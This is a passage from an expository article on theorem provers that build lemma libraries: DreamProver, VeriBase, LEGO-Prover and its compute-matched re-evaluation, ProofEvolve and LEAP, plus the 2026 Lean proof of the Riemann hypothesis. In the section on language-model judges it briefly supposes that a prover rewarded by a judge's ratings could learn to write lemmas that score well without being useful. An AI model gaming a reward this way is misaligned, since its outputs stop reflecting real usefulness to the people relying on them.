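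A pretrained language model has another option, which is to read the library in its prompt. Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, used this in a loop of conjecturing and proving with OpenAI's model o3:

1. The model reads the library and writes conjectures.
2. Lean rejects any conjecture that it can prove directly from an existing theorem in Mathlib or the new library.
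3. The model reads the library again and tries to prove each remaining conjecture, with up to 16 attempts and Lean's error messages to help it.
4. The loop adds the proved statements, with their proofs, to the library.

The library began with definitions of three properties of sets from topology, named P1, P2 and P3 so that the model wouldn't recognize them. The researchers wanted to see whether the loop would find a theorem published in 1965, that the intersection of two sets with P2 also has P2. It did in five of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model wrote each statement and its proof together, never found the theorem in 20 runs with the same token budget.

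The simpler loop produced 328 theorems per run, compared with 106, but their proofs were shorter. Kasaura and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which the language model proves an easy statement in half of its attempts and a hard one in 5%. If each statement gets one attempt, the easy one is ten times as likely to enter the library. With 16 attempts each, the easy one is almost certain to enter and the hard one has a 56% chance, so the easy one is less than twice as likely to enter. Repeated attempts at each statement therefore stop easy theorems from filling the library.

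Kasaura and colleagues tested whether reading the library helped by having the model prove all 2,123 generated theorems again. It proved 99% when it could read the earlier part of the library and 91% when it had only the definitions. It proved the target theorem in seven of 80 attempts with the library and in none of 80 without it.

The published proof of the target theorem doesn't cite any of the generated lemmas. The library seems to have helped by giving the model examples of how to write this kind of proof, so counting citations can underestimate a library's value. A small network trained from scratch probably couldn't learn from proofs in a prompt, but it could train on them.

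### DreamProver's cycle of learning and forgetting

DreamProver combines several of these methods and keeps its library small enough to fit in a prompt. It relies on a pretrained language model throughout and learns from up to about 100 human-written training problems in each field, so it can't show what a prover could discover from axioms. It is still a good example of how to manage a library.

DreamProver alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases, as DreamCoder does. Its library starts empty, and it goes through five cycles. In the wake phase, the language model tries to prove each training problem using the current library. If it fails, it writes an outline with gaps and turns each gap into a smaller theorem. DreamProver checks that the smaller theorems would complete the original proof, and it can break them down again, to a depth of three. The theorems it manages to prove in this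 way are the material for the sleep phase:

1. **Clustering.** The language model describes each theorem in words, including its topic, its difficulty and which results might help to prove it. DreamProver computes embeddings of the descriptions and groups similar ones.
2. **Abstraction.** The model reads each group and proposes general lemmas that could help to prove its members. DreamProver keeps a proposal only if its logical structure is similar enough to that of at least one theorem in the group.
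3. **Forgetting.** When the library is full, DreamProver removes the lemmas that it has used least in past wake phases. This keeps the library below 100 lemmas.
4. **Removing duplicates.** DreamProver compares each new lemma with the library by tree edit distance and discards it if the distance is too small.
5. **Proof.** The model has to prove each remaining lemma before it can enter the library.

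Tree edit distance treats formulas as trees and counts the changes needed to turn one into another. For example, x + 0 = x becomes 0 + x = x after two changes, relabeling x as 0 and 0 as x on the left. The distance is easy to compute and requires no human knowledge, but it ignores what the formulas mean. With the axioms for addition given earlier, x + 0 = x is an axiom, while 0 + x = x needs a proof by induction. Both might well be useful in the library, but a strict minimum distance between entries would exclude the second.

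The main comparison is with Hilbert, a prover that also breaks theorems into smaller ones but doesn't keep lemmas for later problems. The table shows the results when both systems used GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model from OpenAI.

| Result | Inequalities | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 154 | 106 | 43 |
| Solved by the model alone | 56 | 15 | 12 |
| Solved by Hilbert | 89 | 16 | 17 |
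| Solved by DreamProver | 104 | 37 | 26 |
| DreamProver's proofs that use a learned lemma | 71 | 29 | 18 |
| Lemmas in the library | 41 | 75 | 39 |
| Lemmas used at least once | 35 | 29 | 19 |
| Total uses of lemmas | 93 | 37 | 23 |

*DreamProver* reports an average improvement of 61% over Hilbert across the three fields and three language models. The average gives each field equal weight, although number theory improved most and inequalities included the most problems. In total, DreamProver solved 38% more problems than Hilbert.

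DreamProver's proofs were about 50% shorter than Hilbert's. These averages cover only the problems each system solved, and DreamProver probably solved more of the hard ones, so the true difference may be larger. DreamProver reportedly used 48% fewer output tokens, but the figures for the separate benchmarks work out to a little under 40%. Neither figure includes the tokens used to learn the library, which is done once for each field.

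Hilbert also differs from DreamProver in other ways, such as using a smaller specialized prover alongside the language model, so removing parts of DreamProver itself is a better test of the library. On the inequality problems, DreamProver solved 104 with the full method, 76 when it built the library in a single pass, and 53 when it also skipped the clustering. With no library, it solved 55. A badly organized library was therefore no better than none, and DreamProver's advantage depended on refining its lemmas over several cycles.

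The reuse figures are encouraging, but they don't show that most lemmas are widely useful. On average across the fields, 58% of the lemmas helped with at least one test problem, and 71% of the successful proofs used a lemma. In number theory, though, the 29 useful lemmas were used only 37 times in total, so at least 21 of them were used exactly once. Repeated use was common only in inequalities.

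The lemmas are mostly familiar. The number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem and the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and the inequality library includes several results named after mathematicians. The language model had almost certainly seen these in its training data. DreamProver is good at choosing which known results to keep in its library, but we can't infer much from this about whether it could discover them. It also doesn't invent definitions.

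### Changing a definition and everything that uses it

DreamProver can drop a lemma without much trouble, but changing a definition affects every statement that uses it. Mathlib's contributors face this problem all the time. Baanen and colleagues explain that when contributors rename an entry, they keep the old name for several months, with a warning that directs people to the new one.

Bigger changes can require a redesign. Mathlib used to have combined definitions for structures with both an algebraic operation and an order. Five kinds of algebraic structure and four kinds of order require up to 20 combined definitions. Lean searches these definitions automatically to identify a structure, and it has to try every possibility before concluding that none fits. Keeping the algebra and the order separate needs only nine definitions plus a condition that links them. Mathlib's contributors have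 moved towards the separate design because the combined one made the search too slow.

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this work for software verification, that is, proving that programs do what they should. The system uses a language model to solve verification tasks in Lean and then turns the solutions into a library. The definitions are mostly short programs, and VeriBase generalizes each one together with the theorems about it.

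One task, for example, was to sort numbers by their last digit. The solution included a function that inserts a number into a list according to its last digit, and a theorem that the result contains the new number and everything already there. VeriBase replaced "last digit" with an arbitrary ordering rule. It then restated the theorem for the new function, repaired the proof, and checked that the original task still worked.

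When VeriBase adds a solution to the library, it looks for entries that overlap. Suppose the library already defines the list of numbers from l to r, and a new solution defines the list of numbers from 0 to n, with a theorem that x is in the list exactly when x ≤ n. VeriBase discards the new definition but keeps a more general form of the theorem, that x is in the list from l to r exactly when l ≤ x and x ≤ r. If a change breaks other entries, VeriBase tries to repair them, and undoes the change if it can't.

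Zhang and colleagues tested a library built this way on VeriSoftBench, a collection of proof tasks from existing software projects. They removed the projects' human-written supporting theorems and used VeriBase to build replacements from 183 of the tasks. On 100 other tasks, the average success rate of three language models rose from 56.3% to 77.0%. One model reached 81%, close to its 84% with the human-written theorems.

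This is very good evidence that VeriBase can produce useful theorems. It doesn't test how well VeriBase revises definitions, because the projects' code was fixed and the library for this benchmark contains 811 theorems but no new definitions. In a smaller but more relevant experiment on 100 programming problems, one language model solved 69 without a library and 85 with VeriBase's library of 5,940 entries. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the merging and organizing, the library grew to 17,145 entries and the model solved only 65.

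The four-problem difference between the unmerged library and no library could be chance, but the 20-problem difference between the merged and unmerged libraries is probably real. With merging but no generalization, the model solved 71 problems. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of updating dependent theorems from that of the rest of the merging, but it shows that a library can lose its value if nobody organizes it.

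### Doing the same without a language model

A prover that starts from axioms could do much of VeriBase's updating mechanically. Formal proofs record exactly which entries they use, so a program can list everything that a changed definition affects. The prover can then search for new proofs and undo the change if it doesn't find them. It could also leave the old definition in place and prove a lemma linking it to the new one. Existing proofs would still work, but the library would fill up with near-duplicates.

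Forgetting lemmas is also easy to automate. Ota and colleagues store each lemma with its full proof from the axioms, so such a prover could stop offering a lemma to its policy without invalidating any proof that uses it. It could restore the lemma later, reducing the risk of losing a concept like "prime" before it became useful.

Generalization is much harder without a language model. One substitute is anti-unification, which Peano uses to find the common pattern in two solutions. Applied to 2 + 2 = 2 · 2 and 0 + 0 = 0 · 0, it suggests x + x = x · x, which is false when x is 1. A false suggestion does little harm, because the prover has to prove a lemma before keeping it. The bigger limitation is that anti-unification finds only patterns visible in the formulas. DreamProver's language model can recognize that several inequalities follow from a well-known theorem, even if none of them looks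 much like it, because its training data included text about that theorem.

DreamProver's rule for forgetting also depends on people, because it keeps the lemmas that help with its training problems, and people chose those problems. If a prover posed its own problems, the rule could favour lemmas that help prove worthless statements, as other measures of reuse can, and remove better ones to make room.

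## Testing whether the library does the work

A prover with a growing library can get better even if the library is useless. As the library grows, the prover usually also makes more attempts, receives more error messages from the proof checker and uses more compute on each problem. Any of these can raise its score.

If a prover with a library uses more computing per attempt than one without, comparing them after the same number of attempts may credit the library with a gain that the simpler prover could have made by trying more often. Suppose the simpler prover has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each attempt, and the prover with a library needs six times as much computing per attempt. In 100 attempts, the simpler prover succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the computing that the other prover uses for 100 attempts, it could make 600, and its probability of success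 would rise to 99.8%.

Something like this seems to have happened with LEGO-Prover, whose library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas.

### LEGO-Prover's design and original claim

Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGO-Prover*, describe a system that turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs in Isabelle. One part of it, the prover, works like this:

1. A language model (GPT-3.5) rewrites the informal proof in smaller steps and suggests lemmas that might help.
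2. The prover searches the library for lemmas similar to these suggestions and adds them to the model's prompt.
3. The model writes a formal proof, including any new lemmas it needs, and Isabelle checks it.
4. Lemmas that pass the check enter the library. Those that fail go on a list of requests, along with the suggestions from the first step.

Another part, the evolver, runs at the same time. It tries to prove the requests and rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general, for instance by replacing particular numbers with variables.

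Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 488 formalized problems, many of them from competitions. With 100 attempts per problem, it proved 55.3% of one half and 50.0% of the other, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier system. (The headline figure for the first half was 57.0%, but this combines two runs of 100 attempts.)

To see what the library contributed, Wang and colleagues removed it and repeated the run on the first half. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 50.4% without the library, compared with 55.3% with it. The gap had widened from 3.3 points after 50 attempts to 4.9 after 100, which they took as a sign that the library became more useful as it grew.

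However, removing the library also meant switching off the evolver. The full system therefore made many more calls to the language model, and it kept returning to lemmas that had failed. We would also expect the gap to widen if it came from this extra work rather than from the stored lemmas.

### Use and reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn’t*, checked whether LEGO-Prover's proofs contained its lemmas. They and their follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, distinguish several things that people might mean by "using the library":

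- Direct use means that a proof contains a stored lemma word for word. A looser version of the test looks only for the lemma's name.
- Soft use means that a proof contains an altered version of the lemma.
- Reuse means that the solutions to at least two problems use the same lemma, either directly or softly.

Reuse matters most for the claim that a prover builds on its earlier work. A lemma that helps with only one problem may have made that proof easier to find, but the prover could have proved it while working on that problem and then discarded it.

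In LEGO-Prover's published logs, only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, reached the prover's prompt in successful attempts. Just one of them appeared word for word in two solutions. The names of six lemmas appeared in two solutions, and no lemma's name appeared in three.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran a version that gave each problem its own library. Unlike the original comparison, this kept the evolver and removed only the sharing between problems. With separate libraries, the system solved one fewer of the 12 problems. A test this small can't rule out a modest benefit from sharing, especially since a library built from 12 problems contains little to share.

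For the follow-up, the same researchers ran LEGO-Prover with three newer models. With GPT-4o-mini, it produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. Thirteen of these contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name, so the model could use the library. But no lemma appeared word for word in solutions to two different problems, in any run with any model. One lemma's name appeared in solutions to two different problems in the GPT-4o-mini runs, but it was part of a faulty step that an automatic repair program replaced, so the final proof didn't contain it.

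The soft-use score is the percentage of a lemma's symbols or words that appear in the proof in the same order. For example, x + 0 = x has five symbols. If the closest match in a proof is y + 0 = y, three of the five match, so the score is 60%.

Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved into the model's prompt were more likely to closely resemble a solution than lemmas it had written but not retrieved, so the model was borrowing from what it saw. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled solutions to two different problems.

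### The comparison at equal cost

If the lemmas weren't carrying over between problems, something else must explain LEGO-Prover's higher scores. The follow-up study compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which the model turns the informal proof directly into a formal one. Judging by the price of the model calls, one LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

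The table shows the share of problems solved. Draft-Sketch-Prove had 100 attempts per problem with GPT-4o-mini and 50 with the other models.

| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
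| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover was ahead in every row except the first. At the same cost, it led in only one, by 0.7 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

The equal-cost version of LEGO-Prover had only three to 17 attempts per problem, which may have given its library too little time to grow. The researchers therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, until it had cost as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well or better with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't afford to extend the o3-mini runs that far.

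*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with TroVE, a system that stores Python functions for solving mathematical word problems. TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% without the stored functions. When both versions could call the model 15 times per problem, the version without stored functions scored 24%. TroVE reached 25% only after the researchers fixed an error in how it picked its final answer. Across 3,201 problems in the earlier study, just three correct solutions had reused a learned function.

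The LEGO-Prover study tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on only about 12 to 49 problems, and LEGO-Prover's prompts weren't designed for a reasoning model like o3-mini. The soft-use score also misses proofs that follow a lemma's general strategy in different words. The problems may offer few chances for reuse if they have little in common beyond facts already in Isabelle's library. The results are strong evidence that LEGO-Prover's library wasn't worth the resources it used on miniF2F, but they don't show that a library can't help on problems that share more structure.

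### A library that carries over

*ProofEvolve* provides evidence that a library can help. The system it describes breaks a theorem into subgoals, and Lean checks every step. When the system proves a subgoal, it stores the result as a lemma for later problems. If a stored lemma's conclusion matches a new goal, the system can apply the lemma, and any unproved assumptions become new subgoals.

One experiment used invented families of theorems in which the later ones are built from lemmas that the earlier ones establish. The system proved 19.8% of the theorems when it kept its library and 7.3% when it started with a fresh library for each one. Everything else stayed the same, so the carried-over lemmas must explain the difference. But these theorems were designed to share lemmas, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what would happen on ordinary problems.

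The researchers also turned off the step that applies stored lemmas, this time on 60 olympiad-level problems. With the same amount of computing, the average number solved fell from 32 to 14. The stored lemmas include subgoals from earlier in the same problem, so we can't tell how much of the benefit was due to lemmas from other problems.

A third experiment used theorems from Lean Workbook. A language model attempted 9,584 of them once each, and its 5,546 successful proofs became the library. The model then attempted 744 other theorems, again once each. Averaged over three runs, it proved 49.5% of them with no examples in its prompt, 49.6% with eight random proofs from the library, and 53.4% with the eight that seemed most relevant. The random proofs served as a control, and they show that the gain from the relevant ones didn't come simply from a longer prompt with more Lean code in it.

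Across the three runs, the model used the relevant examples to find 351 proofs of theorems it had failed to prove without them. Of these, 322 (92%) weren't copies of any proof in the prompt. But the gain of 3.9 points amounts to only about 87 extra proofs over the three runs, so the model must also have failed with the examples in about 264 cases where it had succeeded without them. Many of the 351 proofs were therefore due to luck. A second attempt without examples would probably have gained more than 3.9 points.

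These results are compatible with the findings about LEGO-Prover. The made-up theorems guaranteed opportunities for reuse that miniF2F may not have offered. ProofEvolve can also apply a stored lemma as a single checked step, whereas LEGO-Prover relied on a language model to copy the lemma into its proof. In the Lean Workbook experiment, the old proofs served only as examples to learn from, and the soft-use score could easily miss that kind of help. That experiment also didn't count the computing used to build the library.

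### A test procedure

These cases suggest a series of tests for any prover that builds a library, including one that starts from axioms.

1. Give a prover without the library the same total computing, including what it took to build the library. If building it costs B and the prover uses it on N problems, each problem's share is B/N. In the Lean Workbook experiment, this comes to about 13 extra attempts for each of the 744 test theorems, but to less than a tenth of an attempt if the same library served 100,000 theorems. It counts against the library if the prover without it does as well at any realistic N.

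2. Run the same prover with its library growing, frozen, reset before each problem, and replaced by random lemmas of similar length. If freezing the library makes no difference, the newest lemmas aren't helping. If resetting it makes no difference, nothing useful is carrying over between problems. And if random lemmas do as well, the prover's way of choosing lemmas is worthless. Random lemmas can even do harm. *LeGend* (2026) describes a system that suggests lemmas to a program for verifying circuits. On 200 circuits, its suggestions led to 15 more proofs, while random lemmas left the program with fewer proofs than it had found with none.

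3. Count reuse in the final proofs, after deleting any steps that the conclusion doesn't depend on. It counts against the library if most lemmas appear in the proofs of one problem or none. *DreamProver* includes a count of this kind. A low count isn't decisive, because lemmas can also help as examples. A high count isn't decisive either, since the prover may be citing lemmas that it could have reproved in a step or two. Deleting the most-cited lemmas and running the prover again would show whether it needs them.

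4. Use problems that neither the prover nor its designers used to build the library, and remove any that nearly match a stored lemma. It counts against the library if the gain disappears. Near-matches are common. In the Lean Workbook experiment, the researchers had already removed duplicates automatically, but a panel of language models still led them to discard 256 of 1,000 test theorems. Zhang and colleagues provide a good positive result for VeriBase. A library built from tasks outside three software verification benchmarks raised the average success rate on them from 63.0% to 73.0%, and tasks took 13% less time on average.

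5. Measure the gain from each generation of the library. Save the library after every generation, train a fresh policy with each version for the same length of time, and test them all on the same problems. It counts against continued growth if the scores level off while the library keeps expanding. In the Lean Workbook experiment, libraries of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,546 proofs gave gains of 3.3, 2.6, 4.2 and 3.9 points. Most of the benefit had arrived with the first 1,000 proofs.

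6. Give the lemmas to a different prover, as Ota and colleagues did with GPT models, and give it random lemmas as a control. If the lemmas help only the prover that found them, they may just make up for quirks in its policy. This would be a milder failure than the others, because a stronger prover may simply not need the help.

The second test can also separate the library's effect from the effects of other parts of a system, provided researchers vary each part separately. *CircuitProver* (2026) reports a test on 63 hardware verification tasks, with and without a theorem library and with and without advice on how to write the proofs. With a limit of 40 rounds, the library raised the number of solved tasks from 58 to 63 without the advice and from 60 to 63 with it. Since 63 was the maximum, harder tasks might have shown a larger effect. When the library was available, the advice didn't change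 the final total, but it reduced the number of rounds needed to solve every task from 29 to 18.

### Tests for definitions

Definitions need their own test, because a library's success could come entirely from its lemmas. We can test one new definition by comparing two copies of a prover, only one of which may use it, and we can test all the definitions together in the same way. For one copy, we replace every defined symbol with the expression it stands for, in both the lemmas and the problems. If that copy solves as many problems as the other, the definitions weren't helping.

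A test of the library should repeat the search without its definitions, not just expand them in a finished proof. Boolos's proof stays short when its two definitions, "inductive" and p, are expanded, but the provers couldn't find it without them.

The prover could do worse in this test just because expanded formulas are longer, and a neural network may handle long formulas badly whatever they mean. To check for this, we could name random expressions that are about as long and as common as the defined ones. If these names help just as much, the prover's own definitions may be useful only as abbreviations.

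Removing definitions one at a time would show which ones matter, but the results are easy to misread. If a prover needs both "inductive" and p to solve Boolos's problem, removing either one loses the proof, so adding up the separate losses would count the same proof twice. A definition can also look useless because another one does the same job, so it helps to remove related definitions as a group too.

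### Why a measured gain beats a judge's opinion

These tests take a lot of computation, so researchers may be tempted to ask a language model which lemmas look useful instead. Kasriel and colleagues used such a judgement as one of their measures for UseFor.

A lemma's usefulness depends partly on the prover, so a judge might well reject the stack agent's odd-looking Thm2, which helped GPT-5, and praise a famous theorem that the prover can already prove easily or never needs.

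Even simpler judgements can be unreliable. In the Lean Workbook experiment, five Claude models judged whether each of 1,000 test theorems was nearly the same as something in the library, and they disagreed on 270. Whether a lemma will help with future proofs is a much vaguer question. Even when similar models agree, their agreement might only reflect what they have in common.

A language model's verdict would become even less reliable if used as a training reward, since the prover could learn to write lemmas that get high ratings without being useful. A measured gain can also mislead because of chance variation or poorly chosen test problems, but more runs and better problems can reduce these errors. The language model's ratings are more useful earlier, for deciding which lemmas to test first.

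## What provers trained on human mathematics add

The strongest provers of late 2026 are language models trained on much of what people have written about mathematics, so they don't start from axioms. They prove theorems far beyond the reach of the stack agent or Minimo. If very hard theorems require new concepts, the hardest theorem a machine has helped prove should be a good place to look for such concepts.

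### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

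Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it.

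In a logical sense, this proof starts from axioms too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the same number as the stack agent has. But the code can use everything in Mathlib, the one library it directly depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones.

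Mathlib also supplies the statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. The check was needed because changing the definition of the zeta function could make the "Riemann hypothesis" trivial. Definitions that appear only inside the proof can't make it trivial. They are conservative extensions, so a checker accepts good and bad ones alike. The certification therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not whether its proof contains new concepts.

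*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is proving an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes that holds throughout some very long stretches of numbers. A zero with real part greater than ½ would break this limit. The zeros are symmetrical about ½, so there can't be any on the other side either.

The proof gets the limit by using chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length x, a chain has about √x lifts. Theta lifts and the other tools in the outline are standard. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The length of the chains is a surprising new use of an existing concept and seems to be one of the most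 original ideas in the proof. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting it.

The proof also constructs its own objects. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide describes them and lists the published results the code relies on. But neither Rubinstein's summary of the proof nor the communities' statement identifies which definitions and lemmas are new to mathematics, so we can't tell from them how many Claude and Alpöge invented.

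### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or one line for every 229 in the original. A "readable" edition has about 300,000 lines. The next day, Rubinstein reported that the compact edition had passed every check.

Rubinstein describes the compact edition as a rewriting of the original but doesn't explain what made it shorter. Its 794 files average 96 lines, compared with 99 in the original, so the rewriting seems to have merged or removed whole files instead of trimming each one. This is only weak evidence, because programmers can divide code into files however they like.

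Removing repetition could explain much of the difference. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* charts how much of each file repeats the one before it, to help explain why there are so many files. If many files contain the same argument with only a number changed, one general lemma can replace all the copies. This saving requires good lemmas but no new concepts. Sernau and colleagues may also have found shorter arguments or better definitions, which would be more informative about invention.

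Abandoned files are a less likely explanation. One online commenter reported 204 files that nothing referred to, but according to the map, every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file. Even if the commenter were right, 204 files would be about 0.1% of the total.

The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so line count depends a lot on style. But even the readable edition is 58 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's length came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof rather than from what the theorem requires. This is a problem for any attempt to judge mathematics by its length, because tidying up a proof can make it much shorter without changing the theorem.

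### New to Lean but not to mathematics

We could look for inventions by listing every definition in the proof that isn't in Mathlib. Most of them might still be old, since the code has to define any concept it needs that Mathlib lacks, including those in published papers. We would have to remove the published ones too, which is difficult because a paper and a program can express the same concept in very different ways.

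Formalizing a known concept also involves choices. Negative numbers, for instance, can be represented as pairs of natural numbers, which are simple to add but need an extra proof for each new operation. They can also be represented as a natural number with a sign. Each number then has only one form (if zero always has the same sign), but addition has to handle different combinations of signs separately. The choice affects how hard later proofs are, but choosing well is not the same as inventing negative numbers.

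The distinction between formalizing mathematics and inventing it is important for judging libraries that machines write. Some projects have language models translate whole textbooks into Lean. These translations succeed if the Lean statements mean the same as the book's, so a definition with a new meaning would be a mistake. Even a very large library made this way is therefore evidence only of skill at formalizing.

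Machines have also relied on people to put the basic concepts into Lean first. Given only the paper, a system from Math, Inc. turned Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. But Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the system couldn't formalize proofs in many other areas because Lean still lacked the building blocks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that this limit is now much weaker, at least when an expert guides the work.

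OpenAI's release of October 2026 was broader. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that it contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. This is evidence that a model can prove a great deal with the concepts it already knows. The results form a library only if some of them build on others. To find out, we would need to count how often the proof of one result uses a lemma or definition that the model introduced for another.

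Written explanations are not always a reliable guide to the concepts in a formal proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Anyone looking for new concepts therefore has to examine the Lean code itself.

### Sharing lemmas within one problem

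Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe an agent that makes lemmas and definitions while it works on a theorem. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, and works like this:

1. The model tries to prove the theorem directly, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.
2. If this fails, it writes a plan with several lemmas and a Lean proof that derives the theorem from them.
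3. Another call to the model reviews whether the plan makes the problem easier.
4. Each lemma becomes a new goal, and the agent treats it in the same way.

LEAP stores the goals and plans in a graph. A goal needs only one successful plan, but a plan succeeds only if the agent proves all its lemmas. Plans can share a lemma, so the agent has to prove it only once. The model can also propose lemmas that the current plan doesn't need, in case they help later.

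Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems. It solved 34 without sharing lemmas between branches and 42 with sharing, including five more of the 30 harder problems. This is good evidence that sharing lemmas helps, although a difference of eight problems is too small to measure the benefit precisely. The result also fits with the failure of LEGO-Prover's library, since different plans for one theorem are likely to need the same facts, while unrelated competition problems may have little in common.

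LEAP can introduce definitions as part of a plan, which creates a new way for its plans to become circular. On one problem from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, a version of LEAP without the reviewer proposed a lemma stating that two sets, PermsA and PermsB, have the same size. It replaced these names with longer expressions to get a new lemma, then put the names back and proposed the original statement as another lemma. LEAP rejects circular plans, but the repeated lemma had a different name, so the agent treated it as new and kept repeating the same steps.

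LEAP solved the problem in two attempts with the reviewer but failed all eight without it. This is a single problem, but it shows that definitions can hinder a prover in ways other than adding options to its search. A prover without a language model could avoid this loop by expanding every definition before comparing a new goal with earlier ones, much as Leßmann and colleagues' tool does to find duplicates in Mathlib.

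LEAP builds its graph around one theorem, so it isn't designed to show which lemmas or definitions would be useful elsewhere. It also gets its main concepts from people. It solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Kung and colleagues supplied the formal statements and the definitions needed to express them.

### Can later proofs build on them?

Mathematicians have criticized machine-written proofs because others can't easily build on them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that finding the right concepts is often harder than proving the theorem. In one of Bessis's papers, the main theorem was easy to prove once the definitions were right, and one of those definitions later helped settle a well-known conjecture.

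In the past, a proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence that someone had found a new concept. Bessis argues that AI has made such proofs unreliable evidence. If so, the fame of the Riemann hypothesis is only weak evidence that its proof would contain new concepts.

Bessis also complains that these proofs lack an interface, meaning a set of definitions and lemmas that lets others use the results without studying the whole proof. Mathlib provides one, but Bessis says that Math, Inc.'s 200,000-line formalization of Viazovska's work does not. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, uses "canonization" for the missing step of turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable mathematics that fits the rest of the library. This often requires changing the definitions and sometimes even the theorem.

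Similar complaints had come up earlier. When Poiroux (2025) invited comments in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* on another of the company's formalizations, Matthew Ballard replied that it had "some monster proof bodies".

The most direct criticism comes from the mathematician Daniel Litt, who studied AI solutions to ten research questions in early 2026. Litt, quoted by Bessis, observed that human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology as they work, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". This is better evidence about invention than proof length is. But it concerns older models, and Bessis thought most of the questions were closer to technical lemmas than major theorems, so they gave the models little reason to invent anything.

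The best reply is that machines can also tidy up proofs. In April 2026, Bessis judged that the best models had almost no ability to canonize proofs. Seven months later, Sernau and colleagues took five days to post a version of the Riemann proof that was less than 1% as long as the original.

Routine shortening of proofs is also becoming cheap. *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) describes an entry in a contest for improving Lean proofs. The entry made 60 proofs about 74% shorter and cut Lean's checking work by 80%, with language model costs of no more than $3 per problem. Much of the clutter in these proofs is evidently easy to remove, since a program that tried eight kinds of text edits raised the average score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8 before the entry called the model.

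But UnderPar has to shorten proofs without changing the statements of theorems, while canonizing a proof in Kontorovich's sense often means changing the definitions and sometimes the statements too. VeriBase, the library-building system of Zhang and colleagues, supports the reply better because it generalizes definitions together with the theorems about them. In one experiment, its library helped a language model only when VeriBase had merged and organized the entries. But most of its definitions are short programs, much simpler than the concepts in modern number theory.

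The two versions of the Riemann proof would allow a harder test. Neither covers Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize the zeta function to other number systems. A prover could try to extend the result to them using Mathlib alone, Mathlib with the original proof, or Mathlib with the shorter one, and the total computing needed could be compared. If the shorter version helped much more than the original, the rewriting would have produced something reusable.

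Bessis might not be satisfied even then, because Bessis thinks mathematics has no meaning if nobody understands it. This is a reasonable objection to filling Mathlib with proofs that nobody understands, but it is less relevant to whether a prover can build a library for its own use, since the definitions need to help only the prover.

### Is starting from axioms a handicap?

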